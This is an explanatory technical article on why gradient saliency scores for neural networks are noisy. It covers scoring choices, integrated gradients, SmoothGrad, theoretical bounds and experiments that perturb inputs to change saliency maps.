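# Noise in gradient saliency scores, and attempts to concentrate importance on key tokens

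## What a gradient saliency score measures and what counts as noise

Gradient saliency is a method for explaining a neural network's output. It scores each part of the input by how strongly a chosen output responds to a tiny change in that part. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers, where the parts are pixels, and later applied it to language models, where the parts are words or pieces of words. The scores take little computation and require no change to the model, but they have a reputation for being noisy because they can change a lot when the input or the model barely changes.

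Some researchers try to reduce the noise in gradient saliency scores by averaging. Others add constraints that concentrate a model's attention, or the scores themselves, on a few tokens. We can't say how unstable the scores are, or whether forcing this concentration helps, without first defining "score" and "noise", because the literature uses both words for several different things.

### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

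A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and assigns each token a vector of numbers called an embedding. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the computation for models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The embeddings pass through many layers, which produce a final vector. A matrix converts that vector into logits, one number for each entry in the vocabulary, and a last step converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

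A gradient describes how a single number changes, so computing one requires choosing an output first. For a film review classifier, the output might be the logit for "negative". *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the log-odds that a model will answer HIGH rather than LOW, summing the probabilities of all variant spellings of each word. Choosing a different output can change the scores for the same text.

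Write $f_c(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ for the chosen output, where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. The gradient with respect to that token is

$$\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

A token's gradient is a vector as long as its embedding. Each entry gives the rate at which the output changes as the matching entry of the embedding increases. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every token. In an example that Liu and colleagues timed on a single graphics card, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds.

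### Turning the vector into one score

A token's embedding in a modern model has a thousand or more entries, and the gradient has just as many, but a reader wants one number per token. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient entry by the matching embedding entry and adds the products, so its result can be negative.

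These can disagree even in a toy case. Each of the three tokens in "film drags badly" has an invented two-number embedding, and the model's "negative" logit is a weighted sum of the six numbers, so the gradients are the weights.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 | **3** | 0 |
| drags | (1, −0.5) | (2, 2) | **4** | 2.83 | 1 |
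| badly | (2, −2) | (1, −1) | 2 | 1.41 | **4** |

Each column puts a different token first because the columns measure different things. The differences aren't noise, since the model is linear and its gradient is the same everywhere. Liu and colleagues prove that the L2 norm gives the largest change in the output that an embedding change of fixed small length can cause. Moving "film" by 0.1 in its most effective direction raises the logit by 0.3, and doing the same for "drags" raises it by 0.283. The L1 norm gives the largest change when every entry may move by up to a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, "drags" can raise the logit by 0.4 and "film" by 0.3.

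Gradient times input measures how much a token's embedding contributes to the output. "Film" contributes nothing, because its embedding has a zero in the only position that affects the output. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) propose calling gradient norms measures of sensitivity and keeping "saliency" for scores such as gradient times input. A model can be sensitive to a token that contributed nothing to this prediction. The distinction is a good one, but "gradient saliency" normally covers both.

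Real models show the same disagreement. In a film-review sentence from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), the token "eastwood" receives the highest score by L2 norm and the lowest by gradient times input. To test which reduction finds the tokens a model relies on, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues added training examples in which special tokens determined the label, trained classifiers on the combined data, and checked whether each method ranked those tokens at the top. On BERT, a language model from 2018, the L1 and L2 norms did equally well, finding 87% to 100% of the planted tokens across nine test sets. The plain average of the gradient's entries found 34% to 46%, and gradient times input found 29% to 59%. Positive and negative entries cancel in a plain average, as they would for "badly" in the table.

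The norms are not always better. On an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, gradient times input found every planted token when a single token determined the label, while the L2 norm found as few as 37%. Bastings and colleagues also ran each test on only one trained model.

### Integrated gradients

All the scores so far use the gradient only at the actual input, which goes wrong when the output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.993, so the feature accounts for nearly all of it. But the gradient at $x = 1$ is only about 0.034, so a purely local score makes the feature look irrelevant.

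Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, deals with this by averaging gradients along a straight path. The path starts at a neutral baseline input $b$, such as a row of zero vectors, and ends at the real input $x$. For token $i$ the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f_c\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

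In the example above this gives 0.993, the full change. In general, the tokens' scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. Gradient times input is the crudest version of this method, with a zero baseline and a single step. Both give the same scores in the linear toy model, where 0, 1 and 4 add up to the logit, 5.

The drawback of integrated gradients is that its scores depend on the baseline. When Bastings and colleagues planted single tokens in short film-review sentences, integrated gradients on BERT's logits found 29% of them with a zero baseline, 71% with BERT's mask token as the baseline and 79% with its padding token. Increasing the number of integration steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, so a more precise calculation did not make up for a poor baseline.

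### Attention weights

Attention weights are a different kind of number. At each layer a language model updates a token's vector with a blend of information from several tokens, and the attention weights are the proportions of the blend. The model computes a relevance score $e_i$ for each token and converts the scores into shares:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}.$$

Softmax turns relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0 into attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights always sum to one, so if one token gains weight, the others must lose it. Gradient norms have no fixed sum, so they can all be large or all be close to zero, and concentrating the attention weights need not concentrate the gradients.

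Bastings and Filippova argue that attention weights are the wrong tool for finding which input tokens led to a prediction. An attention weight applies at one point in the computation, and the vectors it helps combine may already contain information from other tokens. A gradient takes into account the whole computation from the input embedding to the output. Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 study by Jain and Wallace, who found that attention weights often failed to correlate with gradient scores and that very different weights could often produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation, and proposed tests for when it might be one.

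Both sides worked mostly with small text classifiers, where attention may hardly matter. Random attention weights barely hurt such models, while uniform weights badly damage a translation system. A mismatch between attention and gradient scores also counts against attention only if the gradient scores are right. *GRAIL* (2026), which uses gradient scores to steer training, likewise treats attention as an unreliable sign of causal effect, but describes the gradient only as a local sensitivity signal.

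### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people would mark as important. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two, and show why with a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because plausible highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation can only measure plausibility.

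*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) called gradient maps of images noisy because they highlighted pixels that looked random to a human eye. This is a complaint about plausibility, and the paper acknowledged that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still described it as uncertain whether such noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method, and a tidier map is not evidence for either explanation.

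### Five things called noise

At least five phenomena go by the name, and each needs its own test.

| Phenomenon | What varies | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation between nearly identical inputs | The input, slightly and at random | Recompute the scores at random nearby points |
| Change under deliberately chosen perturbations | The input, in whatever way moves the scores most | Search for the worst case within a set distance |
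| Change between retrained copies | The random choices made in training | Train several copies and compare their scores on the same input |
| Weight on features that do not matter | Nothing | Compare the scores with a known answer |
| Sampling error in the estimate | The random draws or the number of steps | Repeat the estimate, or enlarge it, with model and input fixed |

Smilkov and colleagues moved gradually from one image to another that humans could not tell apart from it, and found that the gradient for a single pixel changed sharply even though the network classified every image along the way correctly. Calling the gradient unfaithful for this reason relies on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify, that a model making similar decisions on similar inputs must be reasoning similarly. If the function really is that jagged, an accurate gradient must change sharply too. Text complicates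 this because words are discrete, so most points near a word's embedding correspond to no text.

Random nearby points show typical behaviour and can miss rare, extreme changes. The standard worst-case measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the scores that any input within distance $r$ can produce. Random sampling gives only a lower bound on it, and finding the maximum takes a deliberate search. Sarpong and Commey regard it as well documented that an adversary can produce arbitrary saliency maps while hardly changing the prediction. This is alarming if someone has a motive to mislead an auditor, but it is much weaker evidence about how scores behave on ordinary text.

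Retraining is a different issue because it changes the model itself. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports training 50 models on the same data with different random seeds. The order of importance was unstable across models for 23% of feature pairs. That figure rose to 37% when the test data also varied, so a design that let both vary would have overstated the effect of retraining. The scores came from SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features, and the result does not carry over directly to gradients on text.

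Such variation is not necessarily an error, because two copies can be equally accurate and rely on different parts of the input. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network that reached 100% accuracy on its training data while using only the objects near the edge of each image and ignoring equally informative ones in the centre. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, however differently they are built. So if the gradients of two copies differ at an input, the copies compute different functions around it, even if their predictions agree.

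Of the complaints about noise, weight on irrelevant features is the most closely related to faithfulness. Testing for it requires knowing which features the network uses. Training on data with a known rule is not enough, since the network may have learned another rule. Bastings and colleagues guarded against this by checking that their models scored close to 100% on data whose labels could be determined only from the planted tokens, while models trained without the planted examples scored 50%. Zhang and colleagues instead set a network's weights by hand so that it counted pixels of certain colours. They could then measure what share of the total score fell on pixels the network used. However, a feature that has no effect on the output has a gradient of exactly zero, so a non-zero gradient on a comma means that the comma has some local effect, however small or useless.

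Sampling error comes only from how the score is calculated. A plain gradient has none, apart from rounding. Integrated gradients has some because it approximates an integral with a finite number of steps. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a bound on this error that halves when the number of steps doubles and grows with how quickly the gradient varies along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues thought 20 to 300 steps were enough. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model's outputs, uses 512 steps for most of its comparisons and 2,048 for the rest.

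Completeness provides a check on numerical error. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the sum of the scores and the true difference in output equals the numerical error of the integral. But this gap is only the total error, so errors on individual tokens can cancel, and a gap of zero does not show that the baseline is a good choice. *IDGI* (2023) separates numerical error from another problem in integrated gradients, where parts of each step that leave the output unchanged still contribute to the scores of individual features. This is a form of weight on irrelevant features, and computing the integral more precisely will not fix it.

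Methods that draw random samples, such as SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, have sampling error in the strict sense, and it can be large. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP twice on one loan applicant with the same trained model, and the two lists of the top three factors had nothing in common. Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement on their small datasets, and resampling the explanation caused more on their large ones. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), which studied predictions about students on four online courses, found that retraining mattered far more than resampling. Neither source always dominates, so an experiment has to vary them separately.

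Confusing these tests can lead to misleading conclusions. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) defines stability by how far down a ranking the scores stay clearly apart over repeated runs, which is sensible for methods that sample. A plain gradient gives the same scores on every run, so it counts as perfectly stable by this measure unless two features tie, even though it varied widely between Smilkov and colleagues' indistinguishable images.

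## Mathematical explanations of unstable gradients

The sharp changes in gradient that Smilkov and colleagues found between near-identical images are mathematically unsurprising. A gradient is a slope, and two functions can be nearly equal everywhere and still have very different slopes.

Consider a model with one input number and the output

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x).$$

The model's output, $x + 0.1\sin(50x)$, stays within 0.1 of $x$, so for most purposes the model just returns its input. But its slope is $1 + 5\cos(50x)$, which falls from its maximum of 6 at $x = 0$ to its minimum of −4 at $x \approx 0.063$. Both gradients correctly describe the effect of a tiny change in $x$, but the first makes the input look six times as influential as it is overall, and the second has the wrong sign for the overall trend.

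The ripple $0.1\sin(50x)$ is only 0.1 high, but its slope reaches 0.1 × 50 = 5. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) uses a similar ripple to show how little a model's performance constrains its gradients. Adding $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change the gradient by $m\epsilon$ in every input coordinate, and $m$ can be arbitrarily large.

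This only proves that a good model could have wild gradients. Researchers have proposed several reasons why trained networks actually do.

### Kinks in piecewise-linear networks

Many image classifiers consist of linear layers separated by rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions where the gradient is constant, and the gradient jumps at the boundaries between them.

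*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the jump in the gradient with a single unit that outputs $\max(0, x - 10)$. Its slope is 0 just below 10 and 1 just above. Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the jump larger. At $x = 10.01$ the score is 10.01, although the output is only 0.01. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, such as all zeros, and gives $x$ a score of 0.01.

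Smilkov and colleagues attributed visual noise to such jumps and fluctuations, which they thought were essentially meaningless. They called this a plausibility argument and acknowledged that SmoothGrad might sharpen images for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. We also can't tell from the existence of kinks how much the gradient changes from one region to the next.

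Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, analysed gradients in networks with random weights to find out why very deep networks are hard to train. In a toy network with one input number and 200 ReLUs per layer, they computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

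The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over the paths whose ReLUs are all active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that two typical inputs each activate half the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both. Each extra layer therefore halves the fraction of one input's active paths that are also active for the other. Different paths have uncorrelated random weights, so only shared paths make the two gradients correlated. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the gradients is $1/2^L$, or about one in a thousand for 10 layers and one in 17 million for 24.

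Skip connections, which copy a layer's input and add it to the layer's output, slow this decay because the copied signal never passes through a ReLU. With skip connections alone, the correlation falls as $(3/4)^L$. If the network also uses batch normalization, which rescales its activity at each layer, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$. The predicted correlation for 100 layers is then 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's own contribution is scaled down to a tenth.

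The theorem is weaker evidence about saliency scores than its name suggests. It describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as training proceeds. It also concerns pairs of typical inputs, whereas two nearly identical images activate mostly the same units, so their gradients share far more paths than the formula assumes. Language models such as Llama have skip connections. They also have no kinks, because they use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, but the sine example shows that a smooth function can have the same problem.

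### Saturation

A gradient can also be too small. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network with two inputs that computes

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - i_1 - i_2).$$

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the gradient is zero for both inputs. Setting only one input to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0, so together the inputs account for the whole output. This levelling-off is called saturation, and integrated gradients is meant to handle it.

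In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) checked how common saturation is in Google's Inception image classifier. They raised the brightness of each of 30 random images from black to normal. The score of the winning class flattened out for every image, and for most images this happened at about a fifth of normal brightness. The logits and the network's intermediate layers also flattened out, so the final conversion to probabilities was not the only cause.

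Sundararajan and colleagues found the same thing in an LSTM that predicted the next word of news text. As they scaled the embeddings of ten preceding words from zero to their normal size, the predicted probability levelled off before the end. In one sentence, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". "Claimed" had the highest gradient score, 0.0054, while "more" scored −0.0009. Integrated gradients gave "more" a score of 0.66. That score looks right to an English speaker, but they didn't test whether the model relied on the word, so the example mostly supports plausibility.

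The slope of each of these curves at the real input equals the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. If a curve is flat there, this sum is near zero, but individual gradients may still be large, because large positive and negative scores can cancel.

Saturation by itself explains why a heatmap fails to highlight important features, but it produces visible noise only indirectly. Heatmaps usually show scores relative to the largest one, so once the important features have slopes near zero, small slopes elsewhere stand out. Srinivas and Fleuret make a similar point about the gradient of the loss, which is close to zero when a model is very confident, so random variation from training can swamp it.

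One of the Inception images seems to fit this account. The network classified a photograph as a reflex camera with 99.4% confidence, but most of the highlighted pixels lay above and to the left of the camera. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the confidence rose slightly, to 99.7%, so the classification didn't depend on them. They then recomputed the gradients on the altered photograph, and most of the bright pixels were still outside the camera.

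### Irrelevant features that pass through ReLUs

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, complained that researchers had built new methods on the kink and saturation hypotheses without rigorously testing either. They proposed instead that saliency maps are noisy because networks don't filter out irrelevant features, which stay active through every layer. A pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if, in every layer, at least one ReLU that it feeds is active, so the background would have no gradient if the network filtered it out early.

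Their first experiment tested whether the scattered pixels in noisy saliency maps really do matter. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels. Test accuracy hardly changed. The trained network's saliency maps were still non-zero on the patch, even though it contained no information about the class.

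The gradient correctly shows that the network responds to the uninformative patch, although Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful. Their design may have encouraged this response. At least when they compared attribution methods, they put the same patch in every image, so training never penalized the network for being sensitive to changes there.

In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images, then switched off activity in the network's intermediate layers, either on the object or on the background. They measured how far the correct class's logit stayed above the highest other logit. Switching off object activity reduced this margin much more. Yet in the activity maps, the network seemed to retain background features about as often as object features. They judged this by eye and left the measurement to future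 work, so the central claim about filtering has only qualitative support.

They also traced how the noise builds up in a version of Inception. Irrelevant regions had fairly small gradients near the output, but these grew through repeated multiplication as they propagated back towards the pixels.

#### What RectGrad removes

Kim and colleagues' remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, changes the backward pass. Let $a_i$ be the activity of unit $i$ in some layer and $R_i$ the gradient arriving at it from the layers above. Ordinary backpropagation passes $R_i$ through a ReLU whenever $a_i > 0$. RectGrad passes it only when

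$$a_i R_i > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen percentile of these products in that layer. At the input, it multiplies the surviving gradient by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero.

In an example from the paper, four units have activities 3, 2, 1 and 0 and gradients 1, 10, −100 and 1,000, so their products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit may pass, RectGrad keeps the one whose product is 20. It drops the unit with −100, which has the largest effect, because that effect counts against the class. RectGrad therefore removes evidence against the prediction as well as weak evidence for it, though many weak contributions could matter together.

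The user also decides how sparse the map is. In their main visual comparisons, Kim and colleagues used the 98th percentile, which lets through at most about 2% of the units in a layer. On photographs of a butterfly, percentiles between 80 and 90 highlighted the insect and nearby flowers, while percentiles above 95 highlighted mainly the spots on its wings.

To check whether the maps identified useful pixels, they deleted between 10% and 90% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images according to each method's ranking and retrained the network. Deleting the top-ranked pixels should hurt accuracy a lot, and deleting the bottom-ranked ones only a little. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

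| Ranking method | Top-ranked pixels deleted | Bottom-ranked pixels deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| RectGrad | **0.5385** | **0.3382** |

The plain gradient did no better than a random ranking. RectGrad was clearly better only at finding unimportant pixels. It barely beat gradient times input at finding the most important ones, and that comparison used only three trained networks at each deletion level.

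None of these experiments isolates the effect of kinks or saturation. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which target those problems, still gave the random patch a noticeable share of the score. But so did most other methods, and DeepLIFT, which also targets saturation, gave it little. The hypotheses are compatible, since a network can have kinks, saturate and carry irrelevant features at once.

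### Adding the same function to every logit

The explanations so far take for granted that the gradient of a logit is worth explaining. Srinivas and Fleuret question this. A classifier turns its logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities with softmax. Add any function $g(x)$ to all of them, and it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

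The probabilities and the loss stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g(x)$, which can be any vector.

In the toy review "film drags badly", the "negative" logit had a gradient of (3, 0) for "film", which gave that token the highest L2 norm. Subtracting three times the first number in the embedding of "film" from both the "negative" and the "positive" logit doesn't change the classifier's predictions, but it makes this gradient zero.

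SmoothGrad does not remove the gradient of $g$, because it averages that gradient along with the rest. The difference between two logits is unaffected by $g$, which cancels in the subtraction. Log-odds, probabilities and the loss are also unaffected. The ripple argument still applies to all of these outputs.

Like the ripple, the shift shows only what is possible. Srinivas and Fleuret also propose that the logit gradients of ordinary networks look structured because a logit can also serve as an estimate of how common an input is among examples of its class (formally, an unnormalized log-density). Its gradient then points towards more typical images of the class, so the map would look sensible whether or not it reflects how the network tells classes apart.

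They tested this on CIFAR-100 by training networks whose implicit density fitted the data better or worse than usual. Score matching improves the fit directly, and penalizing large gradients improved it too. Both methods produced cleaner maps that were better at identifying pixels the network could do without. The network whose density was trained to fit worse had the noisiest maps. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2% with score matching and to 76.6% with the gradient penalty.

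Srinivas and Fleuret then used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to delete from the ordinary network's inputs. The two regularized networks' gradients worked better for this than the ordinary network's own gradients. A map computed from one model can therefore score well as an explanation of another, probably because it captures what images of a given class look like. A clean map, or even a good result on a deletion test, does not prove that the scores describe the model being explained.

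### SmoothGrad as the gradient of a smoothed function

SmoothGrad leaves the model alone and averages its gradients over $N$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Each entry of the noise $\varepsilon_k$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. To see what this estimates, define a smoothed version of the model, whose output at $x$ is the average of the original outputs around $x$:

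$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)].$$

Moving $x$ by a small amount moves every noisy copy by the same amount. The slope of the average is therefore the average of the slopes:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)].$$

As $N$ grows, SmoothGrad approaches the exact gradient of $f_\sigma$. Sarpong and Commey's conditions for swapping the gradient and the average are roughly that $f$ is reasonably well behaved and its gradient doesn't grow too fast. ReLU networks meet these conditions because adding random noise almost never puts the input exactly on a kink.

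For the sine example, averaging with $\sigma = 0.05$ multiplies the ripple by $e^{-(50 \times 0.05)^2/2}$, or about 0.044. The ripple's contribution to the slope falls from 5 to 0.22, so the exact smoothed slope lies between about 0.78 and 1.22. The noise must be wide enough to cover a substantial part of a ripple. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the slope would still range from about −3.4 to 5.4.

These figures assume an infinite number of samples. With a finite number, SmoothGrad still removes fluctuation between nearby inputs but adds sampling error. Individual slopes around any point have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so an average of 50 slopes has a typical error of $3.5/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.5, which is more than twice the size of the remaining ripple. Cutting the error to 0.05 would take about 5,000 samples.

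#### Why absolute values break the identity

Many implementations ignore the sign of the gradient, and Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer saliency maps on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Taking the absolute value after averaging gives the size of the smoothed function's slope, but Sarpong and Commey point out that taking it before averaging breaks the identity, because the average of absolute values generally differs from the absolute value of the average.

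The difference can be large. Give the sine model a second input that contributes nothing except a ripple:

$$f(x, y) = x + 0.1\sin(50x) + 0.1\sin(50y).$$

With $\sigma = 0.05$, the ordinary average gives $x$ a score within 0.22 of 1 and $y$ a score within 0.22 of 0. If we take absolute values before averaging, the positive and negative slopes no longer cancel, and both scores are about 3.2. The random fluctuations then give $y$ a steady, high score even though it is nearly irrelevant.

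The same thing happens with text if someone computes the L1 or L2 norm of a token's gradient for each noisy copy and averages the norms. Averaging the gradient vectors before taking the norm avoids this, although sampling error still inflates the result. For example, an error of 0.5 in each of 1,000 embedding entries has an L2 norm of about 16.

#### The smoothed score describes a different function

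SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of the smoothed function $f_\sigma$, rather than of the function $f$ that the model computes. For the unit that outputs $\max(0, x - 10)$, smoothing replaces the jump in slope at 10 with a gradual rise. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the smoothed slope is 0.5 at $x = 10$ and 0.16 at $x = 9.9$. At 9.9 the unit is off and a tiny change in $x$ has no effect, so the plain gradient is correctly 0. The smoothed score of 0.16 is an average slope over nearby inputs, including some above 10, where the unit is on.

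Smoothing also does little to fix saturation unless the noise is large enough to move inputs out of the flat region. In the two-input network above, with both inputs at 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, nearly every noisy copy stays in the flat region, so the smoothed gradient is still practically zero.

With more noise, SmoothGrad averages gradients over a wider region around the input, but that region includes inputs the model would never receive. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied SmoothGrad to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using noise with a standard deviation of 20% of the pixel range. About 12.6% of the sampled pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every photograph had some out-of-range values. Drawing more samples doesn't help, since the exact average also includes these impossible images.

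Embeddings have no such range, but noise adds up across their many entries. With 1,000 entries and $\sigma = 0.05$, a noisy copy typically lies about 1.6 away from the original, or 32 times $\sigma$. Whether the model's behaviour at that distance is relevant to the actual sentence depends on how far apart the model's word embeddings are.

### What a robustness bound guarantees

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, prove a limit on how fast SmoothGrad scores can change. Suppose the output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, for any input whatsoever. Then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

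$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla f_\sigma(x')\| \le \frac{2F}{\sigma^2}\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The proof differentiates the smoothed function twice. Both derivatives can act on the bell curve of the noise instead of on $f$, so kinks in $f$ cause no trouble:

$$\nabla^2 f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top - \sigma^2 I)\,f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

Since $|f| \le F$, each of the two terms in the bracket contributes at most $F\sigma^2$, so their sum divided by $\sigma^4$ is at most $2F/\sigma^2$. Doubling $\sigma$ cuts this bound to a quarter.

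Probabilities satisfy the theorem's assumption about $F$ with $F = 1$, but logits are generally unbounded. The sine model is also unbounded because $x$ can grow forever, but its ripple is bounded. The $x$ term adds only a constant slope, so we can apply the theorem to the ripple alone. With $F = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, the theorem limits the smoothed slope's rate of change to 80 per unit of $x$. The actual maximum is about 11, compared with 250 before smoothing, so the bound is about seven times too high even in this simple case. The bound also applies only to the exact average and doesn't account for sampling error.

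Wang and colleagues then compare SmoothGrad with the plain gradient. Let $L$ be the steepest slope within distance $\delta$ of the input. If $\sigma$ is larger than $\sqrt{\delta F/L}$, their upper bound for SmoothGrad is lower than their upper bound for the plain gradient. SmoothGrad could still be less stable at that input, just as a number that is at most 10 can be larger than one that is at most 20.

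Well inside a linear region of a ReLU network, the plain gradient doesn't change between nearby inputs, but the smoothed gradient can, because some noisy copies cross into other regions. Right next to a kink, the plain gradient can jump over an arbitrarily short distance, so its rate of change has no finite bound. Wang and colleagues' bound on this rate divides by the distance to the worst nearby point, so it grows without limit there. How often real inputs lie close to a kink has to be measured, because it can't be derived from a worst-case theorem.

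In their own adversarial tests, SmoothGrad was more robust than the plain gradient on most measures, but on CIFAR-10 its pixel ranking changed more than the plain gradient's did.

Bounds of this kind do not guarantee that token rankings are stable. Dividing a model's output by 100 divides the bound by 100 but leaves the ranking just as unstable. Increasing $\sigma$ can have a similar effect, because it tends to shrink both the scores and the differences between them. As $\sigma$ grows very large, a bounded model's scores all approach zero, so they become stable but useless as an explanation.

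## Experiments that disturb the input or retrain the model

A robustness bound gives only an upper limit on how much the scores can change, so measuring the actual change requires an experiment on a trained network. Researchers have altered the input slightly, either at random or in the way that changes the scores most, and recomputed the scores. They have also retrained the same network and compared the scores from the two training runs.

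### Searching for the most damaging change to an image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that alters its saliency map $I$ as much as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\ \text{ and the same predicted label.}$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value, and $D$ measures how much two maps differ. Each map is divided by its total, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor doesn't count as a change.

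The experiments tested three versions of $D$. The top-$k$ attack reduces the share of the total score that falls on the $k$ pixels with the highest original scores. The mass-centre attack shifts the map's centre of mass as far as possible. The targeted attack moves the scores into a chosen region, such as a cloud above a truck.

Each attack takes 300 steps. At every step it calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase $D$, moves the pixel by 0.5 in that direction, and undoes any movement beyond $\epsilon$. After the last step, it returns the image with the largest $D$ among those that kept their label. Choosing the directions requires the derivative of the gradient, which is zero inside each linear region of a ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation during the search and tested the finished images on the original network.

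The main experiment used SqueezeNet, a small image classifier from 2016, and 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. A second experiment used CIFAR-10 and a network with 73% accuracy. Both tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly added or subtracted $\epsilon$ at each pixel. With $\epsilon = 8$, about 3% of the usual 0 to 255 range, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods. Two unrelated rankings of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a standard ImageNet input would share about 2% of their top 1,000, so random noise removed most of the agreement but not all of it.

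The top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks reduced the overlap much further. They also lowered the Spearman rank correlation more, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The labels stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack.

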